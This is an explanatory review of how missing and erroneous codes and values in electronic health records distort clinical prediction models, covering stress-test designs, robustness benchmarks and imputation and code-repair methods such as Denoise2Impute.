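The calibration slope is the number by which differences between patients' scores should be multiplied to fit the outcomes. At a slope of 0.38, the predictions are too extreme, with risks set too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. At 3.11, they are too close to the average. So a model can rank patients better in use than in training and still give them badly wrong probabilities. In models with two predictors, the damage was smaller if one predictor was measured the same way in training and in use.

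The errors behind these figures average out to zero, so they barely change the average predicted risk. Deleting a code with a positive weight can only lower a patient's score, so errors from missing codes don't average out. In the common disease example, 280 of 1,000 patients die, but a model trained on perfect codes would predict only 190 deaths if used where half the codes are missing.

The opposite mismatch, where coding improves after a model is trained, can make the model overestimate risk. A model trained where half the codes are missing predicts that 23% of patients without a code will die, because many of them have the disease. If the hospital then starts to code every case, only 10% of uncoded patients die, but the model still predicts 23%, and the total number of deaths it predicts rises to 331. AI scribes could cause this by picking up neglected diagnoses.

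*Impact of ASA score misclassification on NSQIP predicted mortality* may describe a small real case of wrong codes shifting a prediction. A surgical quality program used the ASA score, which grades how ill patients are before surgery, to predict 30.6 deaths at one hospital in 2014. The actual number was 33. When researchers simulated correcting the misclassified scores, the prediction rose to 33.5. This is close to the actual number, but a difference of two or three deaths could easily be due to chance.

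Hospitals can estimate the effect on a model's predictions before using it if they know how their data will differ from the data used to build it. In *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) propose simulating the expected difference. They illustrate the method with body mass index in a model for the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes.

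### An experiment with dementia records

In *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines* (2025), Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues deliberately added errors to real diagnosis codes. They used data from All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health research database, to predict Alzheimer's disease and related dementias in people aged 55 and over. They selected 6,794 patients, half of whom had a dementia diagnosis. For patients with dementia, they used only codes from before the first dementia diagnosis.

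Because coders often choose different codes for the same condition, Khademi and colleagues grouped the codes into blocks of related diseases. One block covers intestinal infections, for example, and another covers tuberculosis. A patient's value for a block is 1 if their record contains any code in that block.

They then changed 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30% of the data in one of three ways, loosely modeled on Rubin's three categories of missing values:

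- They flipped entries at random, turning 0s into 1s and 1s into 0s.
- They flipped entries in only some of the blocks, and only for the patients with the most diagnoses in the other blocks.
- They turned random 0s into 1s.

This produced 18 altered datasets, all with the original dementia diagnoses as outcome labels. They ran three models on each dataset: logistic regression, gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees) and a linear support vector machine (which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups). As the share of altered data grew, AUROC and accuracy (the proportion of patients classified correctly) fell for all three models under all three schemes.

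The weights changed sharply even at the lowest level of noise. The table shows the effect of random flips in both directions on four of the ten blocks with the largest weights in the original logistic regression.

| Block | No added noise | 5% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 0.980 | 0.366 | 0.070 |
| 63 | 0.876 | 0.434 | 0.021 |
| 2 (tuberculosis) | 0.826 | 0.047 | 0.051 |
| 106 | 0.745 | 0.638 | 0.187 |

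At 5% noise, the largest weight had shrunk by almost two-thirds, and the average of the ten had fallen from 0.75 to 0.24. The order also changed, with block 106 moving from fifth place to first and tuberculosis dropping from fourth to ninth. A researcher using the altered data would have drawn up a different list of risk factors for dementia.

Across all the blocks, the average weight did not change significantly, but the spread of the weights narrowed. Khademi and colleagues call this their most remarkable finding. Shrinkage toward zero would produce this pattern if the positive and negative weights roughly balanced.

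The top ten weights may have fallen partly because they were chosen for being the largest. The largest of many estimated weights tend to be overestimates, especially for diseases that few patients have, and almost any change to the data would lower them.

Khademi and colleagues conclude that even modest noise can hide meaningful signals, and that accuracy and AUROC calculated from noisy records may be misleading. They altered each dataset before fitting the models, so the training and test records were equally faulty. The experiment therefore does not measure the calibration errors that arise when the two differ.

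### How small is 5% noise?

If 20 of 1,000 patients should have the code for a disease, flipping 5% of the entries removes 1 of the 20 true codes and gives false codes to 49 of the other 980 patients. The number of patients with the code more than triples, from 20 to 68, and only 19 of them (28%) have the disease.

With the earlier death rates of 40% and 10%, these flips would cut the code's weight from 1.79 to 0.70. The largest dementia weight fell similarly, and the same effect may explain why the tuberculosis weight fell almost to zero, since tuberculosis is rare in the United States. The weight of a common diagnosis would fall much less. If 600 of 1,000 patients should have a code, a 5% flip leaves 570 true codes and adds only 20 false ones.

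Flipping 5% of entries also invents many diagnoses per patient. The block numbers in the results run to at least 175, and with 175 blocks, the flip would change about nine entries for the average patient. Most of these changes would add a false diagnosis, because most entries are 0.

None of the three schemes is limited to deleting codes, although missing codes are the more common error in the hospital data on laboratory-defined conditions. At SickKids, for example, almost all the errors in the high-potassium codes were omissions. If the codes for the same admissions were perfect, a 5% flip would mostly add false codes, about 2,870 of them, and would delete only about 97 true ones.

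The experiment shows that adding false diagnoses throughout the records can severely distort the weights of a logistic regression, which is a narrower conclusion than the one about "modest" noise. It doesn't show that losing 5% of true codes would do the same. Deleting 1 of the 20 codes in the example would leave the weight at 1.79, and deleting 10 would lower it only to 1.76. But each of the 10 patients whose codes were deleted would then have a predicted risk of about 10% instead of 40%, which a researcher who checked only the weights would miss.

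Khademi and colleagues needed a reference, so they treated the original codes as accurate, but those codes came from ordinary medical records and must already have had omissions. The results at 0% noise therefore come from imperfect records, and the experiment can't show how much the existing errors had weakened the models.

Two other studies suggest that deletions reduce accuracy less than random additions do. *Learning from the experts* (Ravuri, Kannan and colleagues, 2018) used a medical knowledge base to simulate patients with lists of findings, such as fever or jaundice, and tested several diagnostic programs on them. When up to five findings were removed at random from some of the lists, a rule-based system and a probabilistic method lost little accuracy, because the remaining findings usually pointed to the same disease. A neural network lost more accuracy as the share of incomplete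 lists grew.

Adding random findings caused a "huge drop" for every method. Ravuri and colleagues didn't report the figures because some additions may have changed the correct answer. A patient with a runny nose and sore throat probably has a cold, for instance, but one who also can't breathe may have a severe throat infection.

Han and colleagues tested only deletions, using real diagnosis codes. Their performance score for predicting type 2 diabetes fell from 90.77 out of 100 with the complete codes to 88.71 with codes removed.

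## How are models tested against missing and wrong records?

To test a model against missing and wrong records, researchers take patients whose outcomes they know, delete or change some of the entries in their records, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Khademi and colleagues did this with dementia patients' codes. The method is a kind of stress test, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines as an evaluation that observes a model's outputs on specially designed inputs.

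Developers usually test a model on a random part of the dataset that they held back from training. Those records have the same kinds of missing and wrong values, at the same rates, as the training records, so a good score is little evidence of how well the model would perform if those kinds or rates changed.

### The steps of a stress test

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 past stays and wants to know how missing diagnosis codes would affect its readmission model. Its analysts train the model on 8,000 stays and calculate its AUROC on the other 2,000. Then they delete a random 10% of the codes in those 2,000 stays and calculate the AUROC again. They repeat this at 20%, 30% and so on, and plot the AUROC against the percentage of codes deleted.

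The analysts chose which fault to introduce (missing codes), at what rates, in which records (only the test records) and how to measure the effect (AUROC). Each choice can change the conclusion. For example, AUROC can't detect that a model's predicted risks are all too low. An average over all patients can also hide changes that cancel out, so D'Amour and colleagues describe two finer checks. Testers can score subgroups of patients separately or compare predictions for the same patient before and after a change.

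Each point on the curve depends partly on which codes were randomly deleted, so careful testers repeat the deletion many times at each rate and report the average and the spread. Training also involves chance, because a neural network starts from random weights that depend on a number called the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in the seed or similar arbitrary choices. The models in each set did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed in stress tests. This happened in every application they studied, including risk prediction from EHRs. A curve from one model may therefore not hold for another model trained in the same way.

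Some published tests are much more limited. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction*, tested a system for predicting catheter-related blood clots on a dataset of 315 cancer patients. They removed one laboratory feature, deleted 10% of the values, or introduced 10% outliers. They tried only one level of each fault, so the results don't show how performance changes as the records get worse. The test set had only 63 patients, so one changed prediction moves accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Shao and colleagues report that their system lost less performance than the systems they compared it with, but small differences could easily be due to chance.

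### Ways to damage a record

The simplest method is random deletion, in which testers set randomly selected codes to 0 or leave selected laboratory values blank. In a bit flip, they reverse each selected code. A third method replaces each selected entry with the corresponding entry from another patient, chosen at random. In *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care*, Ruan, Lan and colleagues (2025) used random corruption of this sort on 5 to 20% of the structured data and left the notes intact.

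The same corruption rate can cause very different amounts of damage. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have the code for a disease, and testers select 20% of the entries in that code's column to corrupt.

| What happens to the selected entries | True codes lost | False codes added | Share of codes that are true afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Bit flip | 4 | 196 | 8% |
| Replacement from another patient | about 4 | about 4 | about 80% |

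Replacement keeps each code about as common as before, and a new creatinine value is always one that some real patient had. But replacement can create combinations that no real patient has, such as a pregnancy code in a man's record.

The model that is most accurate when records are incomplete may be the least accurate when they contain false entries. *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation for Bangla Symptom-Based Disease Prediction* (2026) compares five models that predict a disease from a list of symptoms. When only 30% of the symptoms remained, naive Bayes, which weighs each symptom separately, was the most accurate at 41.2%, and logistic regression was third at 35.2%. When the testers instead added false symptoms at a rate of 2%, logistic regression was the most accurate at 94.7%, and naive Bayes was the least accurate at 89.6%.

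The formula for naive Bayes suggests a reason. A recorded symptom multiplies the odds of disease *a* over disease *b* by the ratio of the symptom's frequency among patients with *a* to its frequency among patients with *b*. If the symptom occurs in 0.1% of patients with the true disease and 20% of patients with another, a single false entry divides the odds of the true disease over the other by 200. The accuracies are averages over 50 random draws, but all the draws use the same split of the data into training and test sets.

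Reversing most of the answers in a patient's history is a harsher test than deleting the whole history. *DynamicDx* (2026) describes AI models that diagnose patients from a video and the answers to questions about their medical history. When testers reversed 80% of the answers and left the video intact, every model became less accurate, and ordering more investigations did not make up for the loss. The testers also kept the questions fixed, so the models couldn't ask a follow-up question that might have exposed a contradiction.

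Coders seldom choose a wrong code at random, so a more realistic test swaps a code for a related one. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* sorts coding errors by their distance in the ICD hierarchy. A near miss stays within the same three-character category, such as E11.65 (type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar) instead of E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications). E10.9 (type 1 diabetes) would be a larger error because it is in the same chapter but a different category. The most distant errors have no relation to any of the patient's true codes. If a model has one column for each three-character category, a near miss doesn't change its input.

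The direction of the swaps can matter as much as their number. *Profiling the inflammatory bowel diseases using genetics, serum biomarkers, and smoking information* reports a test that swapped two related diagnoses, Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, in a model's training labels. With 20% of patients mislabeled, equally in both directions, the model kept about 75% of its explanatory power. In practice, 90% of these misdiagnoses are Crohn's patients diagnosed with ulcerative colitis. When the swaps followed that pattern, the model kept about 80% even with half the labels swapped.

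Testers can also remove a whole type of data, such as all of a patient's notes. This imitates a failed connection between two hospital systems, or a patient whose notes are at another hospital. Deleting scattered entries is a milder test, because the remaining entries of the same kind often contain similar information.

Testers can delete sentences, misspell words or change facts in free text. They need to decide in advance how each edit should affect the prediction. Replacing "hypertension" with "high blood pressure" shouldn't change the prediction. Deleting "no" from "no history of diabetes" creates a false statement, so the test measures how much that error changes the prediction.

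The last design uses gaps that arose naturally. Han and colleagues had diagnosis codes from two sources for the same 445,345 patients. Across seven common chronic conditions, including type 2 diabetes, the AUPRC was 1.9 to 4.4 points out of 100 lower when they predicted from one source's codes than from both sources combined. The largest loss was for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Most scores were lower still with the other source alone.

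Testers who use natural gaps don't have to guess what causes them. But they can't choose how often the gaps occur, and the combined record may also lack some diagnoses. A simpler test compares accuracy between patients with and without notes. The groups may differ in how ill they are, so a difference in accuracy may have little to do with the notes.

Random damage usually affects different patients than real damage does. Amponsah, Bunney and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Acute Coronary Syndrome ICD Codes as Training Labels for Clinical AI*, checked the codes for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, in 619,599 emergency visits. They found 1,647 false codes, and in 80.3% of these cases clinicians had suspected the syndrome and later ruled it out. A random bit flip could give the same code to someone with a sprained ankle. In real records, false codes go mostly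 to patients who looked as if they had the disease, so the rest of the structured data may do little to reveal the mistake.

### Damage to the test records, the training records or both

Damaging only the test records shows how a finished model performs on worse records than it was trained on, for example after a software failure or a move to a new hospital. Damaging the training and test records in the same way shows how well a model can perform where records have always been that bad. Damaging only the training records shows how much poor historical data harms a model that will later receive good records.

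When half of the codes for the common disease are missing from the test records, a one-code model trained on perfect codes predicts only 190 deaths, although 280 occur. A one-code model trained on records with the same gaps predicts all 280. The AUROC is 0.59 in both cases, so a tester who looked only at AUROC would conclude that the missing codes harmed both models equally.

With many inputs, the ranking can change too, because training on damaged records can teach a model to rely less on entries that are often wrong. Ravuri and colleagues tested a neural network on incomplete cases, and it regained most of its robustness when they added two common findings at random to cases during training. A test that damages both training and test records can therefore make a model look much more robust than it would be if records suddenly became damaged after training.

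*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Diagnostic Decision Pathways Using Electronic Health Records* (2024) describes a test in which researchers corrupted the training data of a program that diagnoses types of anemia. At a noise level of 20%, they replaced a fifth of the reticulocyte counts (a measure of young red blood cells) with random numbers close to 2, the cutoff for the diagnosis. The new values therefore gave almost no information about which side of the cutoff a patient's real count was on. At every noise level, the researchers also relabeled 10% of the anemic patients as having no anemia, so the test combines the effects of wrong inputs and wrong labels.

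Wrong outcome labels in the test set can distort a model's measured performance. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning* compares recorded diagnoses of gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy, with validated ones. The EHRs lacked 564 of 3,952 true cases (14%), and 771 of the 4,159 recorded cases (18.5%) were false. Correcting the training labels hardly changed the model's performance, but correcting the test labels raised its measured average precision, which approximates AUPRC.

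When the researchers then added more false cases to the test labels, the AUROC fell sharply but the average precision rose. This is probably because average precision tends to rise with the share of patients labeled as cases, even if the predictions stay the same.

### MuteBench: missing inputs in six multimodal models

*MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to six multimodal models on nine datasets, with over 390,000 samples in total. Most of the datasets contain signals such as heart tracings, sleep recordings or readings from wearable sensors. The closest to a hospital record is MIMIC-IV, which has 5,100 patient episodes and four kinds of input, including text.

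The models use three approaches to fusion. CLIMB and MIRA are channel-independent models, which process each input separately. ShaSpec separates information shared by all inputs from information specific to each one. Flex-MoE, FuseMoE and Maestro are mixture-of-experts models, which send inputs to specialized subnetworks and combine the results.

Zheng and colleagues created two kinds of gap, each at rates of 20% and 50%. For whole-modality gaps, they removed entire inputs at random but always left at least one. For within-modality gaps, they blanked out stretches of time within each signal. They damaged the training, validation and test data in the same way. Including the undamaged condition, they ran 270 combinations of model, dataset and damage, each with three seeds.

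On seven of the nine datasets, losing whole modalities lowered the AUROC more than losing stretches of time within them. On MIMIC-IV at the 50% rate, the AUROC of the mixture-of-experts models fell by an average of 0.072 with whole-modality gaps and 0.013 with within-modality gaps. This is probably because a model can infer a missing hour of heart rate from the hours around it, but has nothing similar to use when the whole signal is gone.

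Attempts to fill the gaps fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues used a generative model to reconstruct missing parts of heart tracings. This raised the AUROC by up to 0.038 when stretches of a tracing were missing, but lowered it by 0.006 to 0.028 when the tracing from an entire electrode lead was missing. The generative model processed each lead separately, so it had no data to work from when a whole lead was missing.

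The mixture-of-experts group had the largest average drop in performance in 16 of the 18 comparisons where whole modalities were missing. But the groups are small, and ShaSpec is the only model in its group. MIRA also has mixture-of-experts layers, although Zheng and colleagues classify it as channel-independent. Model size doesn't seem to explain the result. When Zheng and colleagues retrained one model from each group at a similar size on two datasets, ShaSpec averaged an AUROC of 0.80 with half of the data missing, compared with 0.74 for CLIMB and 0.70 for Flex-MoE.

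On one intensive-care dataset, ShaSpec's average AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.645 when 20% of the inputs were removed. Zheng and colleagues report that several runs on this dataset collapsed, so the rise is more likely to be a result of unstable training than a benefit of missing data.

In most of MuteBench's datasets, a "modality" is a single channel, such as one of the 12 leads in a heart tracing, so only a few results concern the loss of a whole kind of record, such as the notes. MuteBench also tests only missing inputs, not wrong codes or false statements in notes.

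### A high score or a small drop

The model with the highest score on damaged records can also be among those whose scores fell the most. The table shows the MuteBench results for MIMIC-IV when each modality had a 50% chance of being removed. The last column compares each model's drop with how far its original score was above 0.5, the score for random guessing.

| Model | AUROC, complete | AUROC, damaged | Drop | Share of advantage lost |
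|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseMoE | 0.811 | 0.736 | 0.075 | 24% |
| Maestro | 0.805 | 0.729 | 0.076 | 25% |
| CLIMB | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.074 | 26% |
| Flex-MoE | 0.760 | 0.696 | 0.064 | 25% |
| MIRA | 0.741 | 0.681 | 0.060 | 25% |
| ShaSpec | 0.656 | 0.615 | 0.041 | 26% |

FuseMoE ranks patients better with half of its inputs missing than ShaSpec does with complete inputs, so a hospital should prefer FuseMoE even though it has the second-largest drop and ShaSpec has the smallest. ShaSpec's score fell less because it started closer to 0.5, the score for guessing. All six models lost about a quarter of their advantage over guessing, so on this dataset the differences in the drop mostly reflect the differences in the starting scores.

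The score at the expected corruption rate is the better guide for choosing a model, but the drop in score is more useful for testing whether a design protects against damage. If a model that reads codes and text has an AUROC 0.05 higher than one that reads only codes, and stays 0.05 ahead as testers delete more codes, the text has added information but hasn't made the deletions less harmful. Text protects a prediction only if the gap between the two models widens as the codes get worse.

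### EHR-RobustGym: questions that the record can't answer

In *EHR-RobustGym*, Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested agents, language models that answer questions about patients by writing and running database queries. The agents don't estimate anyone's risk, so the results give little evidence of how a prediction model would respond to a bad record.

The benchmark has 5,486 pairs of questions about the patients in MIMIC-IV. Each pair has a "clean" question that is answerable from the database and a "noise" question that differs in one condition, which makes it unanswerable. One noise question asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0. The patient received insulin at 9:00, but the high potassium result came at 10:00, and there was no later dose. An agent that reports the 9:00 dose is wrong. The correct response is to return no answer and show evidence that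 no such dose exists. Qiao and colleagues changed only the questions, not the database.

On 1,008 test pairs, seven large models handled an average of 62.2% of the clean questions correctly, but only 37.9% of the noise questions. Models with similar scores on clean questions could differ widely on noise questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 succeeded on 83.4% and 82.4% of the clean questions, but on 58.4% and 37.1% of the noise questions. GPT-4.1 declined to answer 80.6% of the noise questions but had adequate evidence for only about a third of those refusals, so refusing often wasn't enough to do well.

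The agents were also inconsistent. When Qiao and colleagues gave each agent four attempts at every question, most succeeded on all four for fewer than half of the questions. GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once on 82.4% of the questions and every time on 44.5%, so its results varied between attempts on about 38% of them, compared with about 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testing each question only once would not have shown this variation. Newer models may do better.

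Training on the benchmark's questions raised the score of Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, from 12.1% to 70.4% on clean questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on noise questions. Another language model graded the answers, which could introduce errors. Two human reviewers checked 688 of the harder questions and judged 92% of them valid, and Qiao and colleagues corrected the problems that the review found.

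These results could matter for risk prediction if hospitals use agents to gather a model's inputs. An agent that reported the 9:00 insulin dose as a response to high potassium would add a wrong entry to a correct record.

### Faults that researchers seldom test

Tests on multimodal data were scarce up to March 2023, when Balendran and colleagues searched the literature for their scoping review. They broke down their 274 studies into 526 combinations of medical specialty, model, data and type of robustness. Images accounted for 31.7% of the combinations, clinical data for 15.6%, and multimodal data for 2.7% (14 combinations).

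Altered inputs were the most common subject, at 27% of all combinations. Tests of missing data mostly involved clinical data, where they made up only about a fifth of the combinations. Balendran and colleagues mention only one multimodal study that considered the loss of an entire modality.

They also found only one study of adversarial attacks on clinical notes, in which testers look for changes that will mislead the model. The testers replaced medical terms and other words or removed adverbs. The result therefore shows how badly a model can fail, but not how much harm ordinary mistakes in notes would do.

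The review probably missed some relevant studies because it searched for words such as "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", and could overlook studies that used "stability" or "reliability" instead. Newer benchmarks have filled some of the gaps. MuteBench removes whole modalities, and *DynamicDx* includes false answers alongside an intact video, but neither changes the wording of a clinical note.

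## Can missing or wrong codes be repaired before the model reads them?

A hospital can add a repair step between the record and the prediction model to fill in blanks, add codes that are probably missing or flag codes that are probably wrong. Blank laboratory values are easier to repair because software can locate them. A missing code appears as a 0, just like a code that was correctly left out, so the repair step has to work out which zeros to change.

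### Filling a visible gap

Suppose a software fault deletes Ruth's second creatinine result, the 1.9 that showed her kidney injury, but leaves her first, 0.9. The table shows how six methods would handle the missing result. The estimates are invented.

| Method | What the model receives | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 1.1, the average of all patients | Missing values are close to the average |
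| Last value carried forward | 0.9 | Nothing has changed since the last measurement |
| Regression imputation | 1.3, estimated from her other entries | Recorded entries explain why values are missing |
| Multiple imputation | Several random draws, such as 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7 | Recorded entries explain why values are missing |
| Missing-value indicator | 1.1, plus a 1 in an extra column that marks the gap | A gap means the same in use as in training |
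| Model that accepts blanks | A blank | A gap means the same in use as in training |

In multiple imputation, developers make several copies of the training data with the blanks filled in, fit the model to each copy and average the weights. Models that accept blanks are usually made of decision trees. At each branch, they send patients with a blank to whichever side fits the training outcomes better.

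Missing-data indicators can be useful because clinicians often decide whether to skip a test based on how ill the patient seems. But Ruth's gap comes from a software fault. If most gaps in the training data meant that a clinician saw no need for the test, the indicator would wrongly lower her predicted risk.

### Planning for blanks at the bedside

Developers know every training patient's outcome and can use it to estimate missing values. If patients who died tended to have high creatinine, a patient who died with no result on file probably had a high value too. Clinicians can't do this at the bedside because they don't yet know the patient's outcome.

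Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, simulated missing data in logistic regressions with two predictors, one of which was missing for 10 to 75% of patients. They advise developers to use multiple imputation and include the outcome in the imputation if the hospital will always supply complete data when it uses the model. If the hospital will allow blanks, they advise leaving the outcome out during training too, so that missing values are estimated the same way in training and in use.

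Regression imputation should never include the outcome. It gives a single estimate with no random variation, so including the outcome makes the predictor seem more closely related to the outcome than it is. Without the outcome, it often did as well as multiple imputation. It is also easier to install in a hospital because it needs only a stored formula.

Missing-value indicators helped slightly when the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself or on the outcome. But they made predictions worse when that chance depended on the outcome and the hospital later supplied complete data. The model had learned to predict a higher risk when a value was missing, so its average predicted risk was too low once no values were missing.

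Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, ran a larger simulation in which the reason values were missing could change between training and use. They advise developers to decide first how the hospital will handle missing values, then train and test the model with the same method. If developers test with a different method, the published performance is misleading, however well they trained the model.

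QRISK, a widely used model for cardiovascular disease, handles missing values differently in training and in use. Its developers trained it with multiple imputation that included the outcome, but in use it fills blanks with the average or most common value. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that such a model would ideally have two versions, one for complete records and one for incomplete ones.

When the chance that a value was missing depended on both the value itself and the outcome, every method of filling in the test data gave a biased estimate of how the model would perform on complete records. Both simulations used only two predictors, so their results are less certain to apply to a model with hundreds of inputs.

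### Accurate filling and accurate prediction

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found, in *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data*, that estimating missing values more accurately did not necessarily improve predictions of survival. They removed values at rates from 10 to 90% in three clinical datasets and compared eight methods of filling the gaps. Two older methods, based on chained regressions and random forests, came closest to the true values.

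*Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) found across 19 datasets that better imputation improved predictions only slightly when the model was powerful. Adding indicators of which values were missing helped even when values were missing completely at random, perhaps because the model could then give less weight to imputed values.

Simple methods can therefore be good enough. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* compares six methods on 300 datasets from a children's intensive care unit with values deliberately removed. Carrying the last value forward gave the most accurate estimates and generally the best predictions, although the average improvement over other imputation methods was only 1.28%.

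The comparison may favor that method. The original records lacked 18.2% of their values, and the researchers first filled many of these gaps by drawing a straight line between the measurements on either side. This makes the "true" values change smoothly, which suits a method that assumes little change.

*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) studied bloodstream infections from catheters at a hospital in Leuven. Indicators generally performed best and took the least computing time, but the researchers warn that indicators rely on the reasons for gaps staying the same, which may not hold over long periods. In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), the choice of method made little difference to predictions of hospitalization when the model used a summary score of several biomarkers.

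### Denoise2Impute: finding the wrong zeros

Even developers who plan carefully for missing test results, as in *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction*, often leave the zeros in the codes unchanged.

Han and colleagues designed Denoise2Impute to find zeros that should be ones. They trained it on pairs of rows, each covering 993 diagnosis codes for the same patient. The incomplete row came from one of their two data sources. The "clean" row had a 1 for every code that appeared in either source. Training worked as follows:

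1. The network received the incomplete row with a random 30% of its entries deliberately masked, which created extra gaps to practice on.
2. A Set Transformer, a neural network for inputs that have no natural order, learned which codes go together. Patients with codes for obesity and high glucose, for example, often have diabetes.
3. The network gave each code a probability of being present in the clean row.
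4. Training adjusted the network to bring these probabilities closer to the clean row. Errors on hidden positives, which are 0 in the incomplete row and 1 in the clean row, counted double.
5. A second round of training set a threshold for each code. If the probability is below the threshold, the 0 stays. Otherwise the probability replaces it.

The double weight in step 4 helps the network find more hidden positives, but it also inflates the probabilities. If a patient coded 0 for a disease has a 10% chance of having it, the estimate that minimizes the weighted error is (2 × 0.1) / (2 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 18%.

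The thresholds only partly correct this. Han and colleagues capped each threshold at the average probability the network gave to zeros that were also 0 in the clean row. They therefore remove the lowest probabilities, but a patient without the disease can still receive a value above 0.

### The best possible repair

The thresholds came from a theorem about the repair with the smallest average squared error. It assumes that a share β of records is undamaged and that the rest have gone through some random process of damage. The best repair is then a mixture:

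repaired row = *w* × row as recorded + (1 − *w*) × estimate of the clean row

*w* = β*p* / (β*p* + (1 − β)*q*)

Here *p* is how often this row occurs among complete records, and *q* is how often it occurs among damaged ones. The weight *w* is therefore the probability that the row is already correct. The estimate of the clean row is the average of all the clean rows that damage could have turned into this one.

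Suppose half of all records are damaged, and rows like Ruth's make up 1 in 1,000 complete records and 3 in 1,000 damaged ones. Then *w* is 0.25. If 40% of the patients with damaged records like hers have diabetes, the best value for her diabetes entry is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.40, or 0.30.

A repair should change a record only as far as the record is likely to be damaged. This is hard to judge from codes, because a short list of diagnoses can belong to a healthy patient or to a sick patient whose record has gaps. Han and colleagues could not calculate *w*, since nobody knows β, *p* or *q* for real records, so they used the learned thresholds instead. The theorem motivates their design but doesn't prove that it is the best.

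### Better codes, slightly better predictions

Denoise2Impute recovered codes better than earlier methods. Averaged over the 993 codes, its AUPRC was 65.5 out of 100, compared with 62.2 for the best earlier method and 51.9 for the unrepaired rows. Han and colleagues put the advantage over earlier methods at about 2%, and the advantage on later prediction tasks at only about 0.5%.

Denoise2Impute was tested on hospital readmission, using a prediction model trained on 1.1 million patients and tested on 546,000. The model's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, where higher is better) was 20.74 with the original codes, 20.89 with the best earlier repair method and 21.51 with Denoise2Impute. A bad repair can also make predictions worse. The softImpute method, which treats every 0 as missing, lowered the AUPRC to 18.58.

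The table shows how much of the lost accuracy a repair can recover when models predict chronic diseases. It gives AUPRC out of 100 for each of the two sources before and after repair, and for the combined codes.

| Disease | Sparser source | After repair | Fuller source | After repair | Both sources combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 78.5 | 79.7 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 40.9 | 42.7 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 58.4 |
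| Asthma | 47.3 | 48.5 | 71.8 | 72.5 | 73.6 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 58.1 | 60.1 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 71.6 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 61.9 | 63.9 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 32.3 | 33.0 | 41.9 | 44.5 | 44.8 |
| Osteoarthritis | 38.1 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 47.1 | 48.8 |

The repair closed 25% to 91% of the gap to the combined codes with the fuller source, but only 5% to 15% with the sparser one. It therefore helped least where the most codes were missing, probably because it infers missing codes from those that remain. Ruth's record has the same problem. Heart failure, kidney injury and diabetes often occur together, so a code for any one of them would make the others more likely, but her record has none of the three codes.

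Denoise2Impute also uses no information about a patient beyond the codes that the prediction model already receives. A powerful prediction model can learn many of the same links between codes, which may be why the predictions improved only slightly even though the codes clearly improved.

### Are the recorded codes right, and is the clean row clean?

Denoise2Impute keeps every recorded 1, so Ruth's false pneumonia code would stay in her row and influence the estimates for her other codes. The method assumes that recorded codes are right, which is mostly true for some diseases. *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network* (October 2026) found that 94% of hospital admissions with a code for type 2 diabetes met the diagnostic criteria, while about one in five admissions that met the criteria had no code for it.

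Combining two sources keeps the false codes from both as well as the true ones. If each source independently gives a false diabetes code to 1% of patients without the disease, about 2% of these patients will have one in the combined row. The network then learns to reproduce these errors.

The clean row also lacks any diagnosis that neither source recorded. Ruth's physician never mentioned her kidney injury, so no hospital or insurer would have a code for it. Her 0 for that code would count as correct in training and testing, and a repair that suggested kidney injury would count as wrong. The reported AUPRC therefore measures agreement with a fuller record, not with the patients' true diseases.

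A hospital with only one source could delete codes from its own records and train a network to restore them, as Han and colleagues suggest. But if it deletes codes at random, the network will learn to fill random gaps, while real omissions tend to affect particular diseases, wards and patients.

### Recovering codes from notes, drugs and test results

Other parts of the record, such as notes, can supply evidence of diagnoses missing from the codes. *Web-based Real-Time Case Finding for the Population Health Management* (2016) describes a program that searched a US state's records for diabetes. In one year it found 5,756 patients whom a search of codes alone had missed, which raised the number of patients found by 9%.

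The text search was also often faster. Of the 21,720 patients both methods found, it identified 30% before their first diabetes code appeared, on average 48 days earlier. This matters because a model can't use a correct code that is recorded after it makes its prediction.

*Undercounting diagnoses in Australian general practice* (2024) compared coded diagnoses with those typed as free text at 84 practices. Across six chronic diseases, 26.4% of patients' diagnoses had no code. Counts based on codes alone missed between 2.6% and 36.7% of patients, depending on the disease.

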